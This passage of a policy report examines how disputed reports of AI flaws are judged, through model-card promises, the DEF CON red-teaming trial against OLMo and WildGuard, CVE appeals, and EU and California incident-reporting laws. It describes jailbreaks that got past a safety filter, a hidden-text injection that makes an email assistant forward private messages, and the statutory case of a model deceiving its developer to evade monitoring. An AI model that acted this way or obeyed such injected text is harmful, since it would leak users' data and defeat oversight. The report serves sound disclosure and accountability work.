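Suppose the email assistant's developer leaves out the 1% figure and writes only that the assistant aims to provide helpful summaries. A reporter could then collect 1,500 false summaries without showing that the developer broke a promise. Or suppose the developer keeps the figure but adds that false statements in long messages are a known limitation. In either case, even a fair panel would probably have to rule for the developer.

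The proposal's list of exclusions is meant for known issues that the developer has "no intent or ability to resolve in the next year". A panel could investigate whether a developer is able to fix a flaw. But this wording would also let a developer exclude a flaw that it doesn't intend to fix simply because the repair is expensive. The developer's self-interest would then affect how it writes the card instead of how it handles each report, and the panel would have no say.

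The common-use clause doesn't solve this, because it adds uses without setting a standard for them. Summarising email is already an intended use of the assistant, but the developer hasn't said how well the assistant should do it.

A panel with some discretion could do more. Cattell and colleagues give the example of an image generator whose developer promises that pictures of professionals will match American demographics. If the card allows no margin of error, even a tiny deviation would break that promise, but they say the panel might not recognise a flaw if the deviation is within industry standards. The panel would then be looking beyond the card in the developer's favour.

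It could do the same for a reporter. If most competing assistants make false statements in fewer than 2% of summaries, the panel could decide that a developer who promises a "helpful" assistant is committing to a similar rate. Developers would object, with some justification, that they never agreed to this. But they would gradually learn from the panel's published decisions what a vague promise commits them to.

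Another approach is to give developers a commercial reason not to exclude uses. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *To Err is AI* that developers usually advertise a model as suitable for almost anything, then rule out uses that prove unsafe. Developers could instead list the uses they support and treat everything else as unsupported. A developer with a short list would face fewer valid reports, but customers would see that its product was good for less, so its sales staff would want a longer list.

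McGregor and colleagues also suggest that a developer unprepared to judge reports about a particular use should prohibit that use and train the model to refuse it. The maker of the email assistant could still exclude medical letters, but only if the assistant stopped summarising them. This rule would discourage exclusions made only for convenience. It would not help with vague promises about quality. Nor would it help with hidden instructions, because an attack is not a use the assistant can refuse.

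### Fifteen false summaries

Even an exact promise can lead to a dispute. Suppose the developer has promised false statements in at most 1% of summaries, and a reporter submits 15 false ones. Whether the developer has broken its promise depends on how the reporter found them:

| What the reporter tested | False summaries found | Failure rate | Has the developer broken its promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
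| 500 messages drawn at random | 15, all submitted | 3% | Almost certainly |
| 10,000 messages drawn at random | 15, all submitted | 0.15% | No |
| 10,000 messages drawn at random | 100, of which the reporter picked 15 | 1% | No clear sign of it |
| 10,000 messages drawn at random | 300, of which the reporter picked 15 | 3% | Yes |
| 500 messages chosen because they looked confusing | 15, all submitted | 3% of confusing messages | Impossible to tell |

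In the first case, an assistant that fails exactly 1% of the time would produce about five false summaries in 500. The chance of 15 or more is about 1 in 5,000, so bad luck is a poor explanation. The true failure rate is probably between 2% and 5%.

When the reporter picks 15 examples from 10,000 tests, those examples alone prove very little. An assistant that only just meets the promised standard would produce about 100 false summaries in that many tests, and the reporter could choose the most alarming. The panel might receive the same 15 summaries whether the assistant does nearly seven times better than promised or three times worse. It therefore needs to know both the number of messages tested and the total number of failures.

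It also needs to know the sampling method, as the last row shows. The reporter who chose confusing messages wasn't dishonest, and the result may be useful. But the developer's promise was about ordinary email, which the reporter didn't test.

Selection can be harder to spot than this. Suppose a reporter tests 500 messages on each of 20 subjects, such as travel and tax, and shows the panel only the subject with the worst result. Even if the assistant's true failure rate is exactly 1% on every subject, there is about a 47% chance that at least one subject will produce ten or more false summaries, in which case the panel would see a failure rate of 2% or higher.

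Developers can also choose their numbers. Suppose nine out of ten emails are one-line replies that the assistant never gets wrong, and it makes false statements about 5% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is 0.5%, which is within the promised 1%, but one in 20 of the summaries people need is false. To prevent this, the developer would have to say in the card which messages the 1% covers.

The panel could avoid relying on either side by drawing its own 500 messages and watching the developer run them. Checking the results at two minutes each would take about 17 hours, which is practical for an important dispute but not for hundreds.

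Average failure rates are also the wrong measure for deliberate attacks. An attacker who finds one hidden instruction that works can send it to thousands of people, so it matters little that 499 other instructions fail. The panel should ask how often that one instruction succeeds.

### The trial at DEF CON

In August 2024 the AI Village, a volunteer group that Cattell leads, tried out the proposal at DEF CON, an annual hacking conference in Las Vegas. The event was called Generative Red Team 2. Its targets were OLMo, a language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, and WildGuard, a second model meant to block harmful requests and answers. When the AI Village announced the event, it warned that "Lying with statistics is possible on both sides" and said it wanted to find out what would go wrong.

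McGregor and colleagues, several of whom sat on the judging panel, write that 495 participants submitted 200 reports over two days. The panel awarded $7,400 of the $10,000 available in bounties. DEF CON Franklin's *DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*, published by the conference and the University of Chicago, gives a slightly higher total of $7,850, shared among 48 people.

Under AI Village's *Rubric*, the judges graded each report on three criteria. For significance, they asked whether it described a violation that called for a change to the model or its card. For consistency, they checked whether published tests already covered the behaviour, and they wanted stronger proof from anyone who contradicted those tests. For evidence, they looked at how the participant had collected and processed the data, and how much there was.

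Most participants were used to ordinary security work, where one successful attack is enough to prove a flaw. They sent in single prompts that got past the filter, and the judges sent most of these back. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* explains that a single failure doesn't show where a model is systematically dangerous, because even if the model behaves properly 99% of the time, anyone can expect to find a failure after about 100 attempts.

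After the first day, the organisers raised the reward for demonstrating a systematic flaw tenfold, to $500, and introduced a $50 reward for a single prompt that produced a violation. They judged all the earlier reports again and paid more than 20 of the smaller bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. They then stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks because participants could produce them in bulk. One security engineer was annoyed when the first reports were rejected and again when his jailbreaks stopped qualifying, but he then built stronger cases and left with $2,350.

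These changes were sensible, and the second look at old reports meant that early participants didn't miss out. But the judges had changed the rules overnight in response to the reports they were getting. This hardly matters at a two-day competition. In a permanent system, though, a developer with the same power could exclude a type of flaw as soon as reports about it became expensive, so rule changes should apply only to later reports.

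The judges also found a fault in the system itself. They had expected a stricter filter, but when WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system only asked OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse. OLMo could still answer, which made jailbreaks easier. Participants couldn't see how the organisers had connected the two models, so they couldn't tell whether they had beaten OLMo, WildGuard or the connection between them. A panel would need access to such details to decide fairly. It might also need help from people who know the system well, which is a reason to involve the developer's staff.

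The platform recorded every prompt and every answer, so participants couldn't hide failed attempts. This solved the denominator problem, but only because the organisers ran the platform. For a commercial product, the developer would have those records.

### A successful report and a new disclaimer

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), won the prize for the best single submission. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, he recalls that the model card didn't mention legal advice. He asked OLMo about laws he had made up, including a Nevada bill on "AI Sanitation", and it described them as though they were real. He submitted eight prompts that worked reliably. The judges asked for 20, so he wrote 12 more.

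The organisers then added a statement to the model card that OLMo might accidentally give professional advice and was no substitute for a qualified professional. McGregor and colleagues believe this makes responsible users much less likely to come to harm. The statement may help people who read model cards, but most users probably never see one.

The new disclaimer also shows how a developer could use the procedure to reduce its obligations. The model still invented laws, but anyone who reported its legal advice the next day would have been reporting a documented limitation. A developer that responded to every successful report this way would keep adding exclusions without improving the model. To prevent this, the panel could require the developer to explain why it changed the card and not the model, or to make the model refuse the disclaimed use.

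Shea-Blymyer also had doubts about the numbers in the card. The organisers had promised that OLMo would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. He wondered whether a refusal rate of 90% for questions about left-handed people would justify an update, and whether one can infer much from a test result about how a model will behave in somebody else's product.

### Who sat on the panel?

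The judges accurately called themselves the "Vendor Panel". They came from the Allen Institute and its partner on OLMo's safety programme, the safety organisation UL Research Institutes. AI Village volunteers and staff from the companies that supplied the software helped them. In AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*, the judges described their role as that of a company deciding whether to fix a flaw or disclose it.

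The trial therefore tested the developer's part of the procedure much more than the independent panel's. The AI Village had promised that independent experts would settle disputes, and the published plan allowed appeals to the event's organisers, but McGregor and colleagues don't describe any such appeal. The organisers would not have been entirely neutral, since Cattell had helped write the proposal they were testing.

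Volunteers acting as ombudspeople took the participants' side. They explained what the judges wanted and helped participants improve their reports until the panel could accept them. McGregor and colleagues say the event would have failed without this personal help. The help may have settled many disagreements before they became appeals, but an ombudsperson who helps someone meet the developer's standard doesn't check whether that standard is fair.

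The incentives were also unusual. The organisers had deliberately put claims in the model card that OLMo couldn't meet, and they wanted participants to disprove those claims. The Allen Institute is a non-profit that publishes its models openly, and the AI Village paid the bounties, so the institute had to do little more than change a document when it accepted a report. A company facing a repair bill of $2.5 million would have had much more reason to dispute a report.

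The trial is more informative about workload. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small scientific peer review. The judges coped by doing quick checks first and examining only the reports that passed. They sometimes needed outside knowledge, such as whether a chemical formula was dangerous. Some decisions also depended on culture, because a picture that is taboo in one country may be acceptable in another. According to Shea-Blymyer, the judges began requiring submissions in English because they had trouble judging answers in Japanese and Korean. The trial involved one model and an audience mostly of hackers, so a popular product would bring a much wider range of complaints.

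### Since the trial

Cattell still wanted a public system for reporting AI flaws, but in his essay *We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security* he concluded that judging reports against each developer's documented promises "doesn't scale". A single report might reveal a fault in the model, the model card, or the tests behind the card, and it would be onerous for every company to work out which by hand.

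Cattell's alternative is a shared list of uses and restrictions, each linked to standard tests. Developers would tick the ones they want their model to support, and a system would generate a card from their choices. This would also reduce the problem of vague cards, because developers would no longer write their own promises or choose their own tests. They could still leave boxes unticked, but customers could easily compare developers' choices. He admits that building this would be an enormous job.

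The AI Village planned a third event for DEF CON in 2025. According to AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3*, faulty tests had given false assurance about how OLMo behaved, so this time participants would earn bounties for finding mistakes in the tests. In June 2026 the AI Village website still described the event as upcoming and gave no results.

No AI developer appears to have adopted the full procedure, and nobody appears to have published a trial with a panel independent of the developer. Avijit Ghosh, one of the proposal's three authors, has since helped to lead the FLARE-AI project, which deals with the earlier stage of submitting reports. Longpre and colleagues designed the project's form so that a reporter can send one report to several developers, coordinators and public databases at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all contributed to the design. The form's eight steps end with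 sending the report.

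## What can appeal routes and independent coordinators do?

Software security already has something like the independent panel that Cattell and colleagues want. If a company refuses to recognise a vulnerability in its own product, the reporter can appeal to people outside the company, who can add the vulnerability to the public CVE catalogue against the company's wishes. Several AI developers now take part in this system, but it covers only security problems, and nobody in it can order a repair.

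### Who decides that a vulnerability exists?

Hundreds of CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) issue the catalogue's identifiers. Many, including OpenAI, issue them for their own products. A CNA reports either to a Root, which recruits and supervises a group of CNAs, or directly to one of two Top-Level Roots, MITRE and the American cybersecurity agency CISA. CNAs of last resort can issue an identifier when no other CNA will.

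The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, give companies that are CNAs a "right of first refusal" over their own products. Anyone who wants an identifier for a vulnerability in one of those products must ask the company first, and the company judges whether there is a vulnerability.

The rules use the usual definition of a vulnerability but also include conditions that allow the "violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Longpre and colleagues define an AI flaw similarly, but their definition extends beyond security.

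The rules say that other CNAs should agree when a company says a vulnerability exists, but no rule tells them to agree when it says there isn't one. This makes sense because a company rarely gains by admitting to a vulnerability it doesn't have. A CNA that can't decide whether a vulnerability exists after an honest effort should issue an identifier, so that people can at least discuss the problem. The policy on discontinued products, which accompanied the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority Operational Rules* (2025), states outright that companies get the first chance to assign an identifier but "cannot stop the assignment" if the programme considers one appropriate.

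Other rules help companies that document their risks. A CNA may decide that a risky default setting is not a vulnerability if the documentation is consistent and widely known. If an authorised user changes a setting and the consequences are well documented, the result should not normally count as a vulnerability either. This second rule would probably cover the Claude Code mode that lets other programs run edited files, since the user has to turn it on.

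### One refused report

Suppose the email assistant's developer is a CNA. A reporter shows that hidden text can make the assistant forward private messages. The developer replies that models are expected to follow text they read, and refuses to issue an identifier.

If nobody has published the problem yet, the reporter has to use the dispute procedure. The CVE Program (2022) laid it out in these steps:

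1. The reporter sends the developer written reasons and evidence. The developer has three business days to acknowledge them and five more to decide. It can take longer, but the reporter may go to the Root if the extension exceeds 15 business days.
2. If the developer refuses again, the reporter can ask the Root to decide, on the same timetable.
3. The losing side can then go to the Top-Level Root.
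4. A Council of Roots may take up the case, and its decision is final. If it declines, the Top-Level Root's decision stands.

The first appeal goes to the company that has just said no. If the developer, the Root and the Top-Level Root each take the standard eight business days, the reporter waits nearly five weeks.

Many people called this procedure a "black box", according to the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2025). In July 2025 the programme's board approved the current version of the policy, which has streamlined procedures and clearer definitions. A year earlier, the CVE Board (2024) had noted that the Council of Roots, the final level of appeal, had no charter setting out its responsibilities.

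A reporter who publishes the problem first can get an answer much faster, because the whole process should then take less than a week. The developer has 72 hours to respond. If it refuses, stays silent, or has already announced that it doesn't issue identifiers for such problems, the Root must decide for itself whether the problem is a vulnerability. If the Root decides it is, it has 72 hours from learning of the refusal to direct another CNA to issue the identifier.

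This gives an impatient reporter a reason to publish before the developer has repaired anything, which could give attackers a working method. Publishing early may also break the developer's disclosure terms and cost the reporter a bounty. The August rules partly address this by requiring a CNA to offer a way to request an identifier without terms that restrict issuing or publishing it. If the CNA doesn't, it loses its right of first refusal and the reporter can go to another CNA, though the reporter could still lose the bounty.

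If MITRE, as Top-Level Root, agrees with the reporter about the email assistant, it can direct its own CNA of last resort to issue the identifier. MITRE explains that such cases are common when companies have a "bug bar" and issue identifiers only for vulnerabilities above a certain level of risk. But MITRE then treats the case as an ordinary request and ranks it among all the others, in a year when AI tools have greatly increased the number of requests. It also won't publish a record until the essential details are public.

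The developer can then object to the record. If the objection has merit, the record gets a "disputed" tag and an explanation. Other members of the programme must show both whenever they display the record. The tag may be temporary or indefinite, according to We Speak CVE's *CVE Records States and Tags*. Red Hat, one of the Roots, also promises to document the dispute in the record whenever it overrules a CNA. Older guidance, the CVE Program's *Process to Correct Counting Issues*, accepts that one person's vulnerability may be "another person's intended functionality".

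### How often do appeals succeed?

Outsiders sometimes overrule a company. According to undated minutes, the CVE Board discussed a case in which a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) reported a vulnerability on a researcher's behalf to the product's maker, also a CNA. The two disagreed about whether it was a vulnerability. MITRE put them in contact, and the reporting CNA eventually published the record. The minutes don't name either organisation, so it is hard to tell how strong the maker's case was.

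The curl project, whose software transfers data, became a CNA partly to keep control. In *a CVE dispute* on daniel.haxx.se, curl's maintainer writes that "it is we who decides" whether a problem gets an identifier, and adds, "No more bogus CVEs." But, posting as bagder, he also shared a notice from MITRE that a reporter had escalated one of the project's refusals. Another maintainer replied that "everyone wants a CVE on their CV". An appeal system has to withstand pressure from reporters who want credit as well as from the company.

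Few disputes are visible in CVE records. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), by the CVE Board member Tod Beardsley, counts 40,480 records labelled 2025. In January 2026, 120 of them carried the disputed tag, and CNAs had withdrawn another 18 after a dispute. Together these make up about one record in 300. Withdrawals were much more common among the 2024 records, where CNAs had withdrawn 82 after a dispute and 105 remained disputed.

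Beardsley suggests that most records may be basically sound, or that the procedure may be so tiresome that only very annoyed people use it. His figures don't show which explanation is right. They are also weak evidence about self-judging because they cover only published records, and if a developer refuses an identifier and the reporter gives up, there is no record to count. MITRE says that disputes over published records are more common than disputes over whether a vulnerability exists, which could mean that companies rarely refuse wrongly or that few reporters appeal.

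An appeal may also end without a clear ruling. One contributor to the oss-sec mailing list complained that disputes often stay open forever and that resolutions don't seem to give a definitive answer. The CVE Board has discussed letting a group with several perspectives make final decisions about permanently disputed records. Other participants preferred to keep showing readers both sides. Their position is easier to defend for ordinary software, which readers can often test themselves, than for a hosted AI model.

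### The limits of an appeal

Those at the highest level of appeal can publish a record, but they can't make the developer repair anything or pay the reporter. They also can't demand the developer's logs under the rules, so they must rely on what the two sides provide. If the evidence is inconclusive, the developer can dispute the record under the 2022 policy on the ground that the product behaves as intended.

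As the programme's main sanction, its board may revoke a company's CNA status after serious or repeated breaches. The company would then lose its right of first refusal but could keep selling the product unchanged.

A report may not lead to a repair even when nobody disputes the vulnerability. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public tally of the vulnerabilities its models have found in other people's open-source software. By 2 November it had disclosed 5,087 to the projects concerned and knew of 629 repairs, about 12%. Many of the reports were probably recent, and volunteers maintain a lot of this software. Still, these were mostly serious problems that human reviewers had checked. A developer that rejects a report altogether is therefore unlikely to repair the problem just because a catalogue lists it.

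### Do the rules cover AI behaviour?

A CNA may not refuse an identifier solely because the product uses AI or runs in the cloud. The rules also set no minimum success rate, so the email assistant's 40% failure rate would not rule out a record. Forwarding private messages to a stranger is a loss of confidentiality, and the reporter would have a good case.

The reporter's complaint is about where the messages went, and the filter that missed the hidden text is only one of the things that might have stopped them. The developer might cite the rule that getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability, but that would address only the filter.

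That rule matters more for jailbreaks, which usually give the attacker no access to anyone's data. A scam letter written by a chatbot may violate the developer's content policy, but it would be hard to call that a security policy. An appeal would probably fail, and an appeal about invented facts or demographic bias would be even less likely to succeed.

The rules leave some room for this to change. CNAs may recognise new types of vulnerability as technology and attitudes change, as happened when people stopped accepting programs that send passwords unprotected. If a consensus forms about a new kind of problem, the programme must consider updating its rules. But such changes would presumably cover AI systems that obey strangers long before they covered biased ones.

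OpenAI narrows the scope further. It generally issues no identifiers for problems on its own servers, where ChatGPT's models run, and issues them only for exploitable vulnerabilities that it considers important. The server exclusion makes sense once OpenAI has fixed a problem, because customers have nothing to install. It is harder to justify while the problem remains open, because users could protect themselves by turning a feature off. The CVE Program has a special tag for products that exist only as hosted services, so it evidently expects some records about them.

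Reporters can also challenge OpenAI's exclusions. Its advance announcement that it won't issue certain identifiers counts as a refusal, so anyone who publishes a problem in an excluded category can ask a Root to decide. The Root would still apply the programme's security definition, so this helps a reporter with a server-side data leak far more than one with a jailbreak.

The rules may even favour a developer whose design causes vulnerabilities in other companies' products. If the design can be used securely, each vulnerable product gets its own identifier, and CNAs should also assign separate identifiers when they are unsure. A single identifier for the shared problem is mandatory only when there is no secure way to use the design. Consistent with this, the identifiers that followed OX Security's research on the Model Context Protocol went to individual products.

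### What changes when an AI developer becomes a CNA?

Callahan's *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* reports that Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026. Its authority covers software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes. OpenAI was a CNA for its own products by November 2025, and Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Amazon had joined before OpenAI.

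Before July, a reporter whom Anthropic had turned away could request an identifier from MITRE's CNA of last resort, which accepts such requests when the company isn't a CNA and won't ask for one itself. Now the reporter has to let Anthropic decide first, then dispute the decision. Joining the programme has therefore given Anthropic more power to judge its own products. In return, Anthropic has to answer requests promptly, explain how it issues identifiers and submit to appeals. A company outside the programme has none of these duties, but it also can't block a record.

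Google is also a Root. If a dispute concerned a product in Google's own branch of the system, the reporter's first appeal beyond the product's CNA could go to another part of Google. The reporter could still take the dispute to MITRE afterwards.

The CVE Program has also designed a separate arrangement for AI companies that find vulnerabilities in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* had quoted one supporter who considered Anthropic a natural candidate to join the program because it had identified vulnerabilities. Under the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, participating companies can issue identifiers for their discoveries. They must provide reproducible evidence and have people check it. The pilot runs for six months before a review.

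A participant in the pilot judges someone else's product, so it wouldn't have to pay for repairs. But it can't issue an identifier for a product whose maker is already a CNA. If Anthropic's researchers found a vulnerability in an OpenAI program, OpenAI would still decide first whether to issue an identifier. This rule stops AI companies from using the catalogue to embarrass their rivals, but it also means that the people best equipped to check a large AI developer's decisions can't overrule them.

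The pilot mostly affects smaller software makers. If a company or volunteer project isn't a CNA, an AI company can issue an identifier 72 hours after contacting it, unless another CNA has already issued one. This would give the AI companies a power over small projects that nobody in the pilot has over the AI companies.

### Mediators and coordinators

Other organisations can help with a disputed report without deciding it. They differ mainly in whether they can publish when the developer objects:

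| Organisation or system | What it handles | Can it publish over the developer's objection? | Can it rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne and Bugcrowd | Reports to companies that use the platform | No | No, it mediates |
| CERT Coordination Center | Vulnerabilities in anyone's products | Yes | No |
| Disclosure Coordination Center (proposed) | AI flaws, especially shared ones | It would help to agree on timing | No |
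| FLARE-AI | All kinds of AI flaw | No, but it can send reports to public databases | No |
| CVE appeals | Security vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes, on whether a record appears |

A mediator at a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which hosts OpenAI's security bounty, can point out that a reviewer has misread a report and ask the developer to look again. That might have been enough when Anthropic closed Johann Rehberger's report within an hour. Mediation is unlikely to persuade a developer that understands the report and has decided not to act. The developer is also the platform's customer, so a mediator has some reason not to push too hard.

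The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has more leverage. Its long-standing policy is normally to publish a vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. It can also contact several companies about the same problem. The survey by Longpre and colleagues shows that it accepts anonymous reports about any system, but its form is for vulnerabilities, so it would be the wrong place to report a biased image generator. AI researchers also seem to know less about it than software security specialists do.

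In 2025 Longpre and colleagues proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center for AI. It would pass a report to all the developers whose systems might share the flaw and help them coordinate repairs and the publication date. This would fill a gap, because some jailbreaks work on many companies' models and the later FLARE-AI paper found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. But the Center would only coordinate, so a developer that insisted its model was behaving as intended could still do nothing.

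FLARE-AI puts part of that idea into practice. Before building it, the team compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts, nine of whom worked for AI developers, from 32 organisations. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports, while nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. The number of fields to fill in ranged from seven on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on one of MITRE's.

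FLARE-AI asks for as few as six pieces of information, stores nothing by default, and lets the reporter choose who receives the result. The recipients can include the AI Incident Database, a public collection that accepts reports of any kind of harm from any AI system, without anyone there having to decide whether the developer was wrong. A reporter can therefore make a complaint about bias or false information public even though the CVE catalogue would refuse it.

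Sending one report to several developers may also make it harder for any one of them to dismiss a flaw. If four companies receive the same jailbreak and three fix it, the fourth will have trouble arguing that the behaviour is just how language models work. This depends on the companies disclosing what they did, which FLARE-AI can't require. The system is also too new for anyone to know whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. So far, its designers have mainly tested early versions with security researchers, who used them to report flaws they had already found.

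### How publication changes the developer's choice

A published record can make a repair worthwhile without anyone ordering it. In the earlier cost comparison, the developer refused a $2.5 million repair because it faced only a 5% chance of losing $20 million. Suppose a public record drives away $1 million of business and raises the chance of the $20 million loss to 8%, because a court would see that the developer had been publicly warned. Refusing now has an expected cost of $2.6 million, slightly more than the repair.

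The disputed tag can reverse this. If the tag reassures enough customers to halve the lost business, refusing costs $2.1 million and the developer has no financial reason to act. The developer may then care more about getting the tag than about winning the argument.

Publication also puts pressure on developers who are right. If a record of a harmless behaviour would cost a developer $1 million in lost business, the developer gains by making any change that costs less, even a useless one. SecurityBrief describes a critical report on the CVE system, which found that maintainers often repair whatever a record lists as a flaw because disputing it would take more effort. The same report gives the example of identifiers issued for a teaching program that its makers had deliberately filled with security holes. So a developer's change after publication doesn't show that the reporter was right.

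The effect also depends on who reads the record. Companies use software that checks their computers against the CVE catalogue, so a record about a program they have installed quickly reaches someone who can complain to its maker. The software doesn't alert them to records about a chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers.

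## When can a regulator overrule the developer?

Some regulators can demand documents, require changes or take a product off the market, even if the developer doesn't agree that anything is wrong. Nobody in the CVE system can order a repair, although an entry in its catalogue can embarrass a developer. Regulators have to learn of a problem before they can act, and they often rely on reports that the law requires companies to file about themselves. A developer may be able to avoid filing by calling the behaviour intended, depending on what triggers the duty to report.

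Some duties arise when the developer concludes that its product has a flaw. If the maker of the email assistant had to tell the authorities about every defect it found, it could avoid reporting by deciding that the assistant is meant to follow the text it reads. Other duties arise when harm occurs, so a maker required to report every leak of more than 1,000 private messages would have to do so whatever it thought of the design.

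A duty based on harm starts only after somebody has been hurt, so a researcher who finds a dangerous behaviour early cannot trigger it. The developer can also still argue that a careless user or another company's software caused the harm. But outsiders can investigate how the harm happened much more easily than what a company meant its product to do.

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, relies mostly on harm. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, such as those that help to choose job applicants or mark exams. Their developers must report any "serious incident" to the authorities of the country where it happened. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition in Article 3(49). It covers an "incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

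- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A malfunction is a departure from what the developer intended, but an incident can occur without one. If a hiring system rejects women because its developer trained it to copy a company's past decisions, it is doing what the developer built it to do, yet the discrimination could still be a serious incident.

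The Commission's draft guidance, published in September 2025, is less clear on this point. Its examples include misclassifications, large drops in accuracy and "unexpected behaviors", according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. These are all failures, so a developer might argue that a behaviour it expected doesn't count. The Act's wording goes against that argument, but DLA Piper notes that companies have criticised many of its terms as vague.

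The developer is the first to decide whether its system caused the harm. It must report the incident once it establishes that the system did, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did, and in any case within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for the most widespread harms. Until the developer has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes, which gives the authorities a better chance of reproducing the behaviour.

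Under Article 85, anyone who believes that a company has broken the Act can complain to a national market surveillance authority, the body that checks products on sale. These authorities can order a developer to correct, withdraw or recall a system. They can act even against a system that meets all the Act's requirements if it still endangers people.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the reporting duty starts. However, in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, in many cases until December 2027. The European Parliament and the member states' governments both backed a delay the following March. Without those rules Article 73 has little to apply to, so its practical effect may be some way off.

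A separate rule, already in force, covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". Article 55(1)(c) requires their developers to track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This gives developers one less reason to stay silent, though they could still be sued.

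The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The explicit right to complain about these models is narrower than the one in Article 85, because only companies that build products on them have it. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the AI Office to a risk.

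The email assistant is probably not a high-risk system, so its maker would have no duty to report under Article 73. If it runs on one of the most capable models, a large leak of messages might count as a reportable serious incident, since EU data protection law protects a fundamental right. A researcher who showed that such a leak was possible, before any attacker caused one, would not trigger either reporting duty.

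### Exploited vulnerabilities under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is the EU's law on the security of software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 has required manufacturers to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. The manufacturer must send a warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

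This duty combines the two kinds of trigger. It depends on an event, because there must be reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the weakness without the system owner's permission. It also depends on the manufacturer recognising the weakness as a vulnerability.

The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. The definition does not depend on the manufacturer's intentions, so calling a behaviour "by design" is not in itself a defence. A behaviour can be both deliberate and exploitable, as OX Security argued about the way the Model Context Protocol launches programs. But in practice, a developer that sincerely sees no vulnerability will not file a report, so the authorities will have to hear about the attacks from someone else.

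Article 15 lets anyone notify the national team or ENISA of a vulnerability. If attackers are already exploiting it, the team must inform the manufacturer. The person who reported it gets no ruling, but the manufacturer can no longer claim it was unaware. National authorities can order corrections and recalls, but most of the security requirements they would enforce apply only from 11 December 2027.

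The Act covers products rather than online services on their own. It would probably cover a coding agent that people install on their computers, including the remote computing the agent needs to work, but it would mostly not cover a chatbot used only through a website.

### Critical safety incidents in California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with exceptionally large amounts of computing power, and it sets a high bar for what they must report. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

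- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

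A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

Unlike the first three kinds, the fourth doesn't depend on harm, and it gives the developer much more to interpret. The developer's staff have to decide whether the model deceived them or made a mistake, and how much the episode adds to the danger. Outsiders are also least likely to see this kind of incident, because the evidence is in the developer's monitoring records.

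The deadline for reporting an incident also depends on the developer's judgement. Under the law as enacted, the developer has 15 days from discovering the incident, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A developer that takes two months to recognise an incident therefore still has 15 days to report it. An analysis by the California State Assembly described the period as running from the incident itself. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

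Members of the public can also report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, through the same confidential portal that developers use, according to the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. A report must give the date, briefly describe the incident, state whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, and explain why it qualifies, according to the text on Counsel Stack. Explaining why an incident qualifies is difficult without the developer's logs. The office must review developers' reports, but it "may" choose whether to review those from the public.

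SB 53 also gives the office no power to order a correction. The state's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, for instance if it fails to report an incident or breaks its own published safety framework. A developer meets the reporting duty if it reports an incident on time, even if it changes nothing afterward.

Outsiders can learn little from the process. The public can't obtain the reports through records requests, and even the versions sent to legislators may omit material companies describe as trade secrets, as CalMatters (2025) explains. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised summary. A person who reports an incident will probably not find out whether the developer reported it too, or how the two accounts differed.

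### How American vehicle safety law works

American vehicle safety law gives a reporter and a regulator more power over a manufacturer's judgement than any of these laws. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can decide for itself that a car has a defect and order the maker to recall it.

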